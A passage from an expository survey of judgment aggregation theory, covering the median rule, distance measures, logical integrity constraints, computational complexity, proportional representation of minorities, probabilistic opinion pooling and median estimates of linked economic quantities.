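None of these rules satisfies independence. Suppose the four members who reject p ∧ q, each of whom accepts either p or q, switch to rejecting all three propositions (000). The same three people still support p ∧ q, but majority voting now gives the consistent result 000, so the median rule changes from accepting p ∧ q to rejecting it.

Everaere and colleagues think a good rule should be able to accept one proposition and reject another that has the same supporters. Suppose the seven members' agenda also included an unrelated proposition, supported by the same four members as ¬(p ∧ q). The group would have no reason to reject the new proposition, which conflicts with nothing, but it would have a reason to reject ¬(p ∧ q), which conflicts with two judgments that have more support. A rule that decides each proposition only by the votes on it has to treat the two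 the same way.

Because this rule lacks independence, it can be manipulated. By Dietrich and List's theorem, any rule without independence sometimes lets a member gain by misreporting an opinion. The two members with 100 think the candidate teaches well but does poor research. If one of them submits 000 instead, 111 and 010 tie. If both do, 010 wins and the committee rejects p ∧ q, as they wanted, but also concludes that the candidate teaches badly, which neither of them believes.

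The median rule can overrule a unanimous group, as an example from Everaere and colleagues shows. Three members vote on 13 propositions, and all three accept one of them, a. The other 12 form four trios, such as b, c and "if a, then b and c are not both true". Nobody who accepts a can consistently accept a whole trio, so each member rejects one proposition in each trio, and no two members reject the same one. All 12 therefore pass by two votes to one.

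If the group accepts a, it has to overrule one of these majorities in each trio. Its judgments then agree with 3 + 4 × 5 = 23 of the members' 39 answers. If it rejects a, it can accept all 12 of the others and agree with 24. The median rule therefore rejects the only proposition that every member accepts. The ranked agenda rule avoids this because it accepts unanimous judgments first, and these can't contradict each other when every member is consistent. This is a strong reason to prefer the ranked agenda rule for a group like the engineers with the leaking valves, who all agreed that something had failed.

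### Counting one disagreement twice

Conal Duddy and Ashley Piggins objected in 2012 that the Hamming distance can count one disagreement twice. Suppose two members judge p, q and p ∧ q, one as 111 and the other as 010. Both accept q, so they disagree about p ∧ q only because they disagree about p. Their Hamming distance is 2, but Duddy and Piggins think the distance between them should be 1.

In practice, a chair could change the result by putting the conclusion to the seven members in four equivalent wordings. The total distance from the votes would then be 20 for 111 and 19 for both 100 and 010, so the committee would reject p ∧ q even though nobody had changed their mind.

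Duddy and Piggins proposed measuring the distance between two opinions as the smallest number of steps needed to get from one to the other through consistent opinions. Going from 111 to 010 takes one step, since no other consistent opinion lies between them, while going from 100 to 010 takes two, through 000. On the hiring committee's agenda, this distance is the number of disagreements about p and q. So minimising the total distance gives the same result as voting on the premises, and it resolves the three-way tie in favour of 111.

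On other agendas, the new distance can leave out most of what members' opinions have in common. Lang and colleagues give an example in which 11 members vote on p, q, r and whether each pair of these has the same truth value. All six propositions win a majority, and the result is consistent. But any two different opinions on this agenda are one step apart, so the rule picks the most common opinion. Three members hold ¬p, q, r and no other opinion has more than two supporters, so the group rejects p even though six of the 11 members accept it.

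Nehring and Pivato keep the Hamming distance and give each question a weight. They agree that counting premises and conclusions equally would be arbitrary, and they prove a version of their theorem for weighted questions under further conditions. Suppose p and q each have weight 1 and p ∧ q has weight w. In the committee of three, 111 wins if w is below 1, and 100 and 010 tie if w is above 1. With the seven members, 111 wins if w is below 3. Premise-based voting is the extreme case in which the conclusion has no weight. Weighting answers the objection, but someone has to choose the weights, and in a close case that choice decides the outcome.

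### Breaking ties

Ties are a bigger problem than the seven-member example suggests. On the hiring committee's agenda, the median rule always produces a tie when the majorities of three or five members contradict each other. The rule avoids a tie only if one of the three conflicting majorities is narrower than the other two. In a group of five, that would require at least four votes for each of two judgments and three for the third, leaving at most four rejections. But each of the five members must reject at least one of the three judgments. Seven is the smallest group in which the rule can resolve this contradiction without a tie-breaker, so it would be of little use to a court of three or five judges.

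Exact ties become less common as groups grow, and Nehring and Pivato point out that the median rule nearly always gives a single result when vote shares can vary freely. A small group can agree in advance how to break ties. A criminal court might favour the defendant, and a committee might let its chair decide. Breaking ties by a fixed order of preference violates continuity, but only at the exact point of the tie.

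A group can also leave the tied questions open. *A General Method for Deciding about Logically Constrained Issues* (Camps, Mora and Saumell, 2010) starts with the share of members who accept each proposition and each negation. Whenever some propositions together imply another, the method raises the implied proposition's support to at least that of the least supported of them. It repeats this step until no support changes. The group then accepts each proposition or its negation, whichever has more support. The method keeps the majority's judgments when they are consistent, and it adopts any judgment that all members share.

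With seven members, p and q each have support of 5/7, so p ∧ q also rises to 5/7. Together, q and ¬(p ∧ q) imply ¬p, which rises to 4/7, and ¬q rises to 4/7 in the same way. The group accepts p, q and p ∧ q. With three members, all six propositions on the agenda end up at 2/3, so the group decides none of them.

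## Explicit constraints, computing time and fair shares for minorities, from 2010

Binary voting describes an agenda by listing its feasible strings, and that list can be very long. Suppose a jury must give a prize to at least one of 30 finalists. This rules out only the string of 30 zeros, so the full list would have 1,073,741,823 entries. Around 2010, the computer scientists Umberto Grandi and Ulle Endriss replaced the list with a logical formula, called the integrity constraint. For the jury it is p₁ ∨ p₂ ∨ … ∨ p₃₀, where each letter stands for a yes to one question. In belief merging, an integrity constraint applies only to the result, but in their framework each member's answers must satisfy it too.

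For the hiring committee, let p₁ stand for "teaches well", p₂ for "does good research" and p₃ for "does both". The constraint is

p₃ ↔ (p₁ ∧ p₂).

An equivalent way to write it is as a set of clauses, which are statements joined by "or". The committee's answers must satisfy all three of these:

- ¬p₃ ∨ p₁
- ¬p₃ ∨ p₂
- ¬p₁ ∨ ¬p₂ ∨ p₃

The members' strings, 111, 100 and 010, satisfy every clause. The majority's string, 110, breaks the last one. Grandi shows that other familiar paradoxes fit the same format:

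| Problem | Constraint | Majority's answers | A clause they break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring committee | p₃ ↔ (p₁ ∧ p₂) | 110 | ¬p₁ ∨ ¬p₂ ∨ p₃ |
| Condorcet's cycle (x over y, y over z, x over z) | (¬p₁ ∨ ¬p₂ ∨ p₃) ∧ (p₁ ∨ p₂ ∨ ¬p₃) | 110 | ¬p₁ ∨ ¬p₂ ∨ p₃ |
| Party vote (three issues, then the party) | p₄ ↔ [(p₁ ∧ p₂) ∨ (p₁ ∧ p₃) ∨ (p₂ ∧ p₃)] | 0001 | p₁ ∨ p₂ ∨ ¬p₄ |
| Divided government (House, Senate, governor) | ¬(p₁ ∧ ¬p₂ ∧ ¬p₃) | 100 | ¬p₁ ∨ p₂ ∨ p₃ |

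The last row comes from an example that Steven Brams and colleagues published in 1993. Thirteen voters fill three offices, with 1 for a Republican and 0 for a Democrat. They all think that if a Republican wins the House, a Republican should also win at least one other office. But the majorities elect a Republican House, a Democratic Senate and a Democratic governor.

A constraint also makes it easy to check a member's answers, because one only has to insert them into the formula. Checking whether a set of compound propositions is consistent, by contrast, can require a long search for truth values that make them all true. But translating an agenda into a constraint can produce a formula exponentially longer than the agenda.

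### Which constraints majority voting respects

Every broken clause in the table has three parts. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* explains why, with a theorem that Grandi and Endriss first published in 2013. Majority voting by an odd number of members always satisfies a constraint exactly when the constraint is equivalent to a set of clauses with at most two parts each. This is the median property, stated for formulas instead of agendas.

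Two examples from de Haan (2018), in *Hunting for Tractable Languages for Judgment Aggregation*, show how small the difference can be. In one, a team that wants either of two software tools has to buy the whole package:

(p₁ ∨ p₂) → p₃, which is equivalent to (¬p₁ ∨ p₃) ∧ (¬p₂ ∨ p₃).

This constraint passes the test, since any majority for a tool shares a member with any majority against the package.

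In the other example, a team that hires both of two researchers has to rent another office:

(p₁ ∧ p₂) → p₃, which is equivalent to ¬p₁ ∨ ¬p₂ ∨ p₃.

This one fails. If three members submit 100, 010 and 111, the team hires both researchers and rents no office.

The test depends on what a constraint means, not how it is written. For example, p₁ ∧ (¬p₁ ∨ ¬p₂ ∨ p₃) contains a clause with three parts, but it passes because p₁ has to be true, which makes the constraint equivalent to p₁ ∧ (¬p₂ ∨ p₃).

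### How hard it is to find the outcome

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the worst-case number of steps grows with the size of the input. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2012) classifies four tasks that a group or its members might face.

| Task | Class | What the class means |
|---|---|---|
| Find the premise-based outcome | P | The number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. |
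| Decide whether a member can gain by lying under premise-based voting | NP-complete | A correct "yes" is quick to check once someone supplies the right evidence. |
| Find the median rule's outcome | Θ₂ᵖ-complete | The task would be quick for anyone who could get instant answers to a small number of NP questions. |
| Decide whether an agenda is safe for majority voting | Π₂ᵖ-complete | A correct "no" is quick to check with the right evidence and instant answers to NP questions. |

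"Complete" means that a problem is at least as hard as every other problem in its class. No method can solve the last three tasks quickly in every case unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Premise-based voting is quick because the group only has to count votes on the simple propositions and work out the compound ones from the results.

The median rule selects the consistent judgment set with the smallest total distance from the members' opinions. For the seven-member hiring committee, this total lies between 0 and 21. One way to find the minimum is to ask whether any consistent set has a total of at most 10, then keep halving the remaining range. Five such questions are enough to find the minimum of 8. One more determines whether a set with that total accepts p ∧ q. Each is an NP question, because anyone given a suitable judgment set can check it quickly.

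The committee doesn't need this method, because it can compare its four feasible strings directly. But an agenda with 50 independent premises has more than 10¹⁵ consistent judgment sets. Endriss and colleagues proved that the problem is this hard by showing that it includes finding the winner under Kemeny's rule for rankings, which was already known to be as hard.

### Finding a lie and checking an agenda

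For the second task, Endriss and colleagues assume that members want to disagree with the group on as few questions as possible. Their proof uses a group of three in which a useful lie is hard to find. Member 3 accepts q₁, which the other two reject, and therefore accepts the conclusion q₁ ∨ (φ ∧ q₂). The formula φ is complicated and built from other premises, and member 3 has the deciding vote on those premises and on q₂. Member 3 can get the conclusion accepted only by reporting answers that make φ true. Finding such answers is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. The agenda repeats the conclusion in many equivalent wordings, so that getting it accepted removes more disagreements than lying about the premises creates.

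An agenda is safe for majority voting if consistent members can never produce an inconsistent majority. Checking this means determining whether every inconsistent set of its propositions has an inconsistent subset of at most two, and there can be exponentially many sets to consider.

The task is much easier if the feasible strings are already listed. It is then enough to check that the majority of any three strings on the list is also on the list. The hiring committee's list fails this test because the majority of 111, 100 and 010 is 110, which is not on it. However, the list may be exponentially longer than the agenda, so the difficulty shifts to producing the list.

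Endriss and colleagues also ask when an agenda is safe for a whole class of rules, meaning that every rule in the class gives consistent results on it. This matters to people who know some of a rule's properties but not the rule itself. The dictatorship theorem concerns only whether at least one acceptable rule is consistent. The agenda p, p ∧ q is safe for majority voting, but not for every rule that satisfies anonymity, unanimity and systematicity. Suppose one member accepts both propositions, another accepts only p and a third accepts neither. The parity rule, which accepts a proposition when an odd number of members do, rejects p, which has two supporters, and accepts p ∧ q, which has one.

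### Easier cases and practical solvers

Worst-case hardness means that no program can handle every large agenda quickly, unless P equals NP. Typical agendas may still be quick to handle, and hardness is irrelevant to a committee with three questions. Endriss and colleagues warn against relying on hardness to stop dishonest members, because research on elections has found that many supposedly hard manipulation problems are easy to solve in practice.

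De Haan argues that the hardness results give too gloomy a picture because they allow any constraint at all. He examines what happens with simpler ones:

| Rule | Clauses of at most two parts | Horn clauses | DNNF circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median rule | quick | hard | quick |
| Closest set to the majority's answers | quick | hard | quick |
| Ranked agenda rule, with a fixed tie-breaking order | quick | quick | quick |
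| Minimising the largest distance | hard | hard | hard |

With clauses of at most two parts, the majority's answers are always consistent, so the first two rules return them. A Horn clause, like the clause about the office, has at most one part without a negation. Consistency is quick to check for such clauses, so the ranked agenda rule is quick to compute, since it needs only a series of these checks. The median rule remains hard to compute because it has to compare whole judgment sets. Minimising the largest distance is hard even with no constraint.

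A DNNF circuit builds the constraint from "and" and "or", and the parts joined by "and" never share an issue. One can therefore find the best outcome piece by piece, adding the best scores of the parts at each "and" and keeping the higher score at each "or". Any constraint can take this form, although the circuit may be enormous. A group can build the circuit before anyone votes and reuse it for every vote under the same constraint. De Haan shows that this approach works well for spending limits, as when residents vote on which city projects to fund.

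Another approach uses SAT solvers, programs that search for truth values that make a formula true. Conati, Niskanen and Järvisalo (2023), in *SAT-based Judgment Aggregation*, used them to compute outcomes under several rules and tested the method on artificial data and real preference data. *Declarative Approaches to Outcome Determination in Judgment Aggregation*, by the same researchers, presents open-source programs that handle much larger problems than an earlier solver-based method for every rule tested. These tests support the view that the median rule is usable on sizeable agendas, but the real data were preferences, not judgments by courts or expert panels.

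Better solvers may also help people who want to cheat. In *Complexity Results and Algorithms for Manipulation and Bribery in Judgment Aggregation*, Conati, Niskanen and colleagues study algorithms for finding useful lies and choosing whom to bribe.

### Why a minority can lose every vote

Suppose five members vote on ten unrelated questions. Three answer yes to all and two answer no to all. Majority voting gives ten yeses, so the two dissenters lose on every question. The median rule and the ranked agenda rule give the same result, because they keep the majority's answers whenever these are consistent.

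This is a problem if members are expressing preferences, for example about public spending, but not if the questions are factual. A court should not reverse some of its findings just to give the dissenting judges a share. In *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions*, Chingoma, Grandi and Novaro (2024) ask how far a group can give minorities a fair share when a constraint links the questions. They measure a member's satisfaction by the number of issues on which the outcome matches the member's answer. Members' answers need not satisfy the constraint. Friends planning a trip, for instance, may not yet know which combinations of flights they can afford.

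Chingoma and colleagues adapt two versions of a standard from committee elections called extended justified representation, or EJR:

- Cohesiveness-EJR: if a group agrees on t of the m issues and contains at least a share t/m of the voters, at least one of its members should get their way on t issues or more.
- Agreement-EJR: if a group agrees on t issues and contains a share α of the voters, at least one of its members should get their way on αt issues or more.

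The two dissenters are 40% of the voters and agree on all ten questions, so both standards entitle them to four. If they agreed on only five questions, cohesiveness-EJR would still entitle them to four, but agreement-EJR would entitle them to only two. Cohesiveness-EJR is so demanding that a group cannot always satisfy it, even without a constraint.

The method of equal shares gives the two dissenters exactly four of the ten questions. Each member gets an imaginary budget of 10, one unit per question, and each decision costs 5, one unit per member. The supporters of a decision split its cost equally, and the method starts with the decisions that cost each supporter least. The three members who want yes pay 5/3 each per question, so their money runs out after six questions. The other two pay 2.5 each per question and can afford the remaining four.

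### What constraints make impossible

Suppose two people have to choose exactly one of two projects, and each wants a different one. Each is entitled to get their way on one of the two decisions, but either outcome gives one person both and the other neither. Chingoma and colleagues therefore let a group complain only if its members can name issues, no more than their share, on which they agree with each other and disagree with the outcome. Changing only those answers must still satisfy the constraint. The person who loses here cannot complain, because they would have to change both answers and are entitled to only one.

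Even with this limit, some constraints rule out a fair outcome. Suppose two people both want project 1, which the constraint forbids, and disagree about project 2. Whoever loses on project 2 gets neither outcome they wanted, and can complain because the constraint would allow that one answer to be changed.

If the constraint fixes no answers in advance, a fair outcome always exists for up to three yes-or-no issues, even under cohesiveness-EJR, but not always for larger agendas. Chingoma and colleagues give an example with eight issues, which we can imagine as a council's plans for a park and a road. The first two questions concern the park and the other six concern the road, and all questions about the same project must have the same answer.

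| Member | Park (2 questions) | Road (6 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| A | no | no |
| B | no | yes |
| C | yes | yes |
| D | yes | no |

Each member is a quarter of the council, and is therefore entitled to two of the eight answers. If the council builds neither, C gets nothing and can complain, because adding the park would change only two answers. If it builds the park alone, B gets nothing and can complain, because dropping the park would also change only two answers. The other two outcomes have the same problem. Both standards fail, and cohesiveness-EJR fails even if it entitles every group to one issue fewer.

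The example depends on how the council counts its questions. If it treated the park as one question and the road as another, a single member would be entitled to at most half a question, so nobody could complain. Proportionality has the same weakness as the Hamming distance, since whoever writes the agenda can change the result by splitting or merging questions.

### Rules that still protect minorities

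Chingoma and colleagues obtain guarantees for constraints made up of simple implications, such as "if we accept a, we must accept b" or "if we accept a, we must reject c". The guarantees depend on a number k. Under a k-restrictive constraint, changing one answer forces changes to at most k − 1 others. They adapt three rules:

- The method of equal shares charges more for a decision that also settles other issues.
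- Greedy MeCorA works like an auction. It sorts voters into groups that agree on many issues, and each group can pay to overturn decisions, at a price that rises every time. Voters who had paid for the old decisions get their money back.
- Local Search PAV starts from any feasible outcome and keeps making changes that raise a total score by a minimum amount. A member who gets their way on u issues adds 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/u to the score, so it helps more to satisfy someone who has little than someone who already has a lot.

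Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no issues, and 40% of the voters agree on all of them. Agreement-EJR entitles them to eight. If they could still complain about the outcome, at least one of them is sure to get their way on this many issues:

| Rule | Guarantee | If k = 2 | If k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method of equal shares | αt/k − 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Greedy MeCorA | αt − (k − 1) | 7 | 4 |
| Local Search PAV | 2αt/(k + 1) − (k − 1) | 5 | 0 |

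The guarantees for Greedy MeCorA and Local Search PAV require voters' own answers to satisfy the constraint. Greedy MeCorA has the strongest guarantee, but Chingoma and colleagues leave open how hard it is to compute its outcome under general constraints. Local Search PAV runs quickly for any fixed k.

For yes-or-no issues, simple implications are clauses with two parts, so these guarantees cover only constraints that majority voting already respects. They show how to be fairer to minorities when consistency is not a problem, but they do not cover the hiring committee's constraint. Chingoma and colleagues name more expressive constraints as a natural next step.

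A weaker standard, priceability, works with every constraint. An outcome is priceable if its supporters can pay for its decisions out of equal budgets and no group has enough money left over to buy a feasible change that all its members want. Suppose one voter answers yes to four questions, another answers no to all four, and the constraint allows only the outcomes 1111 and 1100, where 1 means yes. Then 1111 is not priceable, because the second voter has spent nothing and can afford to change the last two answers. But 1100 is priceable, and it matches each voter on two questions.

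Chingoma and colleagues prove that the basic version of MeCorA always returns a priceable outcome. But prices can be so high that even a member who loses on every question can't afford a change. In the park and road example, MeCorA must return one of the four feasible outcomes, and each of them leaves one member on the losing side of all eight questions.

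## Judgments with more than two values, 2010 to 2026

In a yes-or-no vote, a member who is barely convinced counts as much as one who is certain. If this loss of information causes the contradictions, groups could avoid them by allowing more than two answers or by asking members how confident they are.

More answers alone do not help. Suppose seven organisers have to give speakers A and B different slots:

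| Number of organisers | Speaker A | Speaker B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | morning | noon |
| 1 | morning | evening |
| 1 | noon | morning |
| 2 | evening | morning |
| 1 | noon | evening |
| **Most popular slot** | morning (3 votes) | morning (3 votes) |

If the organisers adopt the most popular slot for each speaker, both speak in the morning. An odd-sized group that votes yes or no by majority can contradict itself only when there are at least three questions, but here two are enough.

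In *Aggregation of Non-binary Evaluations* (2008, journal version 2010), Dokow and Holzman extended their classification of agendas to questions with several answers. They required the group's answer to each question to be one that some member gave. Under this condition, a group can avoid a dictator whenever its agenda is not totally blocked, in a sense adapted to these questions. If the agenda is totally blocked and some question has more than two answers, only dictatorships are possible, provided the constraint does more than restrict pairs of questions. They obtained a complete classification for three answers per question.

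In *Impossibility Theorems and the Universal Algebraic Toolkit*, Szegedy and Xu (2015) completed it for any finite number of answers. They showed that if a totally blocked agenda of this kind allows any rule without a dictator, it allows one for a group of at most three members, so a computer can check in finite time whether such a rule exists. They also proved that the two speakers' agenda allows only dictatorships, even if the organisers may choose a slot that nobody proposed, as long as they follow unanimous opinions.

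### Averaging probabilities

Asking for degrees of confidence makes a real difference. Suppose each member of the hiring committee reports the probability that the candidate teaches well (p), does good research (q), and does both. A member's probabilities are coherent if they can be obtained by dividing 100% among the four possible cases (both, only p, only q, and neither).

| | Both | Only p | Only q | Neither | p | q | p ∧ q |
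|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Member 2 | 10% | 70% | 10% | 10% | 80% | 20% | 10% |
| Member 3 | 10% | 10% | 70% | 10% | 20% | 80% | 10% |
| Average | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% | 60% | 60% | 30% |

The averages are coherent too. The four cases in the bottom row add up to 100%, and the probability of p is still the sum of the two cases in which p is true. Averaging preserves coherence on every agenda, just as the average of several balanced budgets is balanced. It also makes no member a dictator and satisfies independence, because the group's 30% for p ∧ q depends only on the members' probabilities for p ∧ q.

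Averaging has its own drawbacks, such as making propositions look related when every member considers them unrelated. Suppose one member gives p and q 80% each, another gives them 20% each, and both consider p and q unrelated. Their probabilities for p ∧ q are then 64% and 4%. The averages are 50% for p, 50% for q and 34% for p ∧ q, but if p and q were unrelated, p ∧ q would have a probability of 25%.

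Another problem is that the result can depend on whether the group averages its probabilities before or after updating on new information. If the committee in the table learns that the candidate teaches badly, members 1 and 2 should give q a probability of 50% and member 3 should give it 87.5%, for an average of 62.5%. If the committee averages first and then updates, it gets 75%. *Consensus in Motion* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two methods agree if all members had given the same probability to the new information before learning it. Here, members 1 and 2 had given "teaches badly" 20% and member 3 had given it 80%.

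### When only weighted averages remain

A group can give some members' probabilities more weight than others'. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, asked when weighted averages are the only rules that satisfy independence and respect agreement among the members. The answer depends on what respecting agreement means:

- Consensus preservation: if all members are certain of a proposition on the agenda, so is the group.
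- Consensus compatibility: if every member's stated probabilities leave room for certainty about some proposition, even one off the agenda, the group's probabilities leave room for it too.
- Conditional consensus compatibility: the same holds for conditional certainties, such as "if the candidate teaches well, the candidate does good research".

| Requirement, besides independence | Agendas on which only weighted averages meet it |
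|---|---|
| Consensus preservation | Totally blocked agendas that include three or more propositions of which exactly one must be true |
| Conditional consensus compatibility | Agendas with a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions |
| Consensus compatibility | Agendas with more than four propositions, counting negations, that do not form a single chain of implications |

The hiring committee's agenda meets the condition in the second row but not the one in the first. The council's votes on a budget of at least 10, 20 or 30 million form a chain, so they meet none of the conditions. The council could, for example, square the average probability of each "at least" statement, and the results would still be coherent because squaring keeps them in the right order.

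The proof of the first row is short enough to outline:

1. As in the dictatorship proof, total blockedness forces the group to use the same formula for every proposition. Call it D. It turns a list of the members' probabilities into the group's probability.
2. Take three propositions of which exactly one is true. If the members' lists for them are x, y and z, each member's three probabilities add up to 1. The group's must as well, so D(x) + D(y) + D(z) = 1.
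3. If every member gives a proposition probability 0, so does the group. Replacing the first two lists by x + y and a list of zeros therefore gives D(x + y) + D(z) = 1. Comparing this with step 2 gives D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y).
4. A function with this property that stays between 0 and 1 must be a weighted sum. The weights add up to 1, because the group is certain whenever all members are.

Yes-or-no judgments correspond to probabilities of 1 and 0. A weighted average of ones and zeros is always 1 or 0 only if one member has all the weight. Dietrich and List use this to explain why similar requirements lead to averages for probabilities and to dictators for yes-or-no judgments.

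Averaging produces coherent probabilities even for Condorcet's cycle. If his three voters are each certain that their own ranking is correct, the group gives "x is better than y" and "y is better than z" 67% each, and "x is better than z" 33%. These figures are coherent because they amount to giving each voter's ranking a probability of one third. But they do not determine which candidate the group should elect.

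### Turning probabilities back into yes or no

A hiring committee must eventually turn its probabilities into a decision. The obvious method is to accept every proposition whose probability is above a threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the committee accepts p at 60%, q at 60% and ¬(p ∧ q) at 70%. These three judgments contradict each other, as before.

Raising the threshold does not remove the problem. In the lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg described in 1961, a lottery has a million tickets and one winner. Each ticket has a 99.9999% chance of losing, so a person with a 99% threshold for belief would believe that every ticket will lose, although one is certain to win.

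Dietrich and List (2018), in *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs*, show that this problem is general and arises even when one person turns probabilities into yes-or-no beliefs. On the agendas that force a dictatorship in yes-or-no voting, no method can meet all four of these conditions: it works for all coherent probabilities, always gives consistent and complete beliefs, decides on each proposition by its own probability alone, and leaves probabilities unchanged if they are all 0 or 1.

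Their proof treats the share of a group that accepts a proposition as the proposition's probability, so if two thirds of the members accept p, p has a probability of two thirds. These probabilities are coherent when every member is consistent. A method that met all four conditions could therefore turn them into consistent and complete group judgments, one proposition at a time and without regard to who voted for what, but the dictatorship theorem rules this out.

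If beliefs may be incomplete but must still include everything that follows from them, the one method left is to believe only what has probability 1. Dietrich and List think it more sensible to give up independence or relax this closure requirement. Giving up independence can also have odd results. Suppose there are three equally likely cases, and in each, a different two of p, q and r are true. Each proposition then has a probability of two thirds. Someone who treats them as premises and accepts any premise with a probability above 60% will accept all three, and therefore "p and q and r", which has no chance of being true.

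A group could also skip the average and derive its yes-or-no beliefs directly from its members' separate probabilities. Wang and Kim (2023), in *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs*, found that this extra information does not help much. They assume that the group's belief in a proposition depends only on the members' probabilities for it, and that the group accepts whatever all members are certain of. Their main results, in outline, are these:

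- In a group of three or more, suppose the group must also reject whatever every member gives probability 0, and accept whatever follows from its beliefs. On totally blocked agendas with the even-number-negation property, it then believes a proposition only if every member of a fixed subgroup is certain of it.
- If the group must also treat its members alike, everyone has to be certain. This is true exactly when a chain of conditional entailments leads from every proposition on the agenda to its own negation.
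- If the group's beliefs must instead be consistent and complete, no rule works once a single proposition has a chain to its negation and another one back.

The last result excludes even dictatorships, because a dictator who is 60% sure of a proposition must still answer yes or no. The hiring committee's agenda has no such pair of chains, so the committee could reject each proposition unless all members were certain of it. With the probabilities in the table, it would reject every proposition.

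### Estimating connected quantities

Many expert panels estimate amounts instead of probabilities. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives an example in which three experts forecast a country's productivity, employment and gross domestic product (GDP), and agree that GDP is productivity multiplied by employment.

| | Productivity (euros per worker) | Employment (workers) | GDP (euros) |
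|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 million | about 3,016 billion |

The median productivity and employment imply a GDP of 2,756 billion, not 2,900 billion. The averages imply 3,090 billion, not 3,016 billion. Averaging fails here because the equation multiplies two estimates, whereas the laws of probability involve only addition. Claussen and Røisland had described a similar "quantitative discursive dilemma" in 2010.

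Dietrich and List prove that no rule for such a problem can meet six conditions. Four carry over from yes-or-no voting: universality (their name for universal domain), collective rationality, anonymity and issuewise independence. The other two are these:

- Pairwise neutrality: suppose the group splits between two complete sets of estimates, and the set with a certain coalition behind it wins. If the coalition and the other members swap sets, the coalition still wins.
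- Reinforcement monotonicity: if a member switches to the group's own set of estimates, the result does not change.

The theorem applies whenever some combination of three or more values is inconsistent but becomes consistent when any one value is removed. A productivity of 106,000, employment of 26 million and a GDP of 2,900 billion are one such combination. The familiar rules give up different conditions:

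| Rule | Conditions it can violate |
|---|---|
| Median of each quantity | Collective rationality |
| Average of each quantity | Collective rationality, reinforcement monotonicity |
| Most common value of each quantity | Collective rationality |
| Most common complete set of estimates | Issuewise independence |
| Consistent set closest to the members' estimates | Issuewise independence |
| Dictatorship | Anonymity |

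The theorem does not conflict with the results on averaging probabilities, because averages of probabilities are always coherent but violate reinforcement monotonicity. If half a group says 10% and half says 20%, the average is 15%, and a member who moves from 10% to the group's 15% raises the average.

### Exaggerated estimates

Dietrich and List consider issuewise independence and reinforcement monotonicity the easiest conditions to question, but defend them as protection against lying. They call a rule manipulable if a member can ever move the group's estimate of some quantity towards their own by misreporting their opinions. They prove that a rule that satisfies universality and is not manipulable must meet both conditions, much as in the yes-or-no case.

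Averages are easy to manipulate. Expert 2 thinks productivity is 87,000, but the average is 103,000. Expert 2 can bring the average down to 87,000 by reporting 39,000, but would also have to misreport employment or GDP to stay consistent. The median would stay at 106,000 no matter how far expert 2 lowered their estimate. In general, nobody can pull the median of a quantity towards their own estimate by lying.

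Together, the two theorems imply that, for connected quantities like these, every rule that meets the other four conditions is manipulable. Members may still choose to be honest, and they may not know enough about each other's estimates to lie successfully.

### Whether the median finds the truth

In 1907, the English statistician Francis Galton reported a competition in which about 800 people guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. Dietrich and List extend Condorcet's jury theorem to medians of this kind, for any number of connected quantities. Like Condorcet's theorem, their first version assumes that members' errors are independent and that all members have the same chances of each error (homogeneity). Its competence assumption is new: whatever the truth is, each member must have more than a 50% chance of not underestimating a quantity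 and more than a 50% chance of not overestimating it.

The probability that the median is exactly right then never falls as an odd-sized group grows, and it approaches 1. Suppose each member is right 40% of the time, too low 30% of the time and too high 30% of the time. The median is right 57% of the time in a group of three, 84% in a group of 11 and over 99% in a group of 101. Since the true values are consistent, inconsistent medians also become rare.

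The competence assumption is stronger than it looks, because both chances can exceed 50% only if the member has some chance of being exactly right. For a quantity like GDP, that is realistic only if the experts round their figures, but then the figures satisfy the equation only roughly.

Dietrich and List call their assumptions very unrealistic and weaken each of them. The homogeneity assumption matters least, because the limiting result holds even when members differ, if they are competent on average. Choosing the additional members at random also restores the steady improvement.

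Independence is as hard to defend here as in yes-or-no voting. The solution is to hold fixed both the true values and shared influences, such as common evidence, so that only separate errors remain. But shared evidence is sometimes misleading, and members then usually err in the same direction. The second version of the theorem therefore assumes only a tendency to be competent, which means that a member's chance of not overestimating is at least as likely to be, say, 60% as 40%, and similarly for not underestimating.

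Under this weaker assumption, larger groups still do at least as well as smaller ones, but misleading evidence, such as a forged reference that fools a whole hiring committee, can keep them from approaching certainty. The groups' medians may then be inconsistent, because they no longer all approach the truth.

### Making the medians consistent

Restricting the opinions that members may hold can prevent inconsistent medians. The medians are consistent if, for any two members, one gives estimates at least as high as the other's for every quantity. The group then adopts the opinions of the member in the middle, as it does in yes-or-no voting when members line up from left to right. The three experts do not meet this condition, because expert 1 expects higher productivity than expert 2 but lower employment.

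A panel can instead take the medians of some quantities and calculate the rest. The result depends on which quantities it calculates:

| Medians used | Calculated from the equation |
|---|---|
| Productivity and employment | GDP of 2,756 billion euros |
| Employment and GDP | Productivity of about 111,500 euros |
| Productivity and GDP | Employment of about 27.4 million |

Dietrich and List point out that there may be no clear way to choose in a complex system such as an economy or the climate. Experts can also manipulate the calculated quantity. If the panel calculates GDP, expert 2 can raise it from 2,756 to 3,016 billion by claiming that productivity is at least 116,000, which brings it closer to expert 2's own estimate of 3,393 billion.

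### Median or average

Despite these problems, Dietrich and List rate the median above the average. The median is harder to manipulate and requires only that answers can be ranked, so it works for exam grades and for answers such as "likely" and "very likely". The average of experts' estimates of earthquake strength depends on whether they use a linear or a logarithmic scale, but the median expert is the same on both. A few absurd guesses barely affect the median. It also has a democratic justification, since a majority thinks it is not too low and a majority thinks it is not too high.

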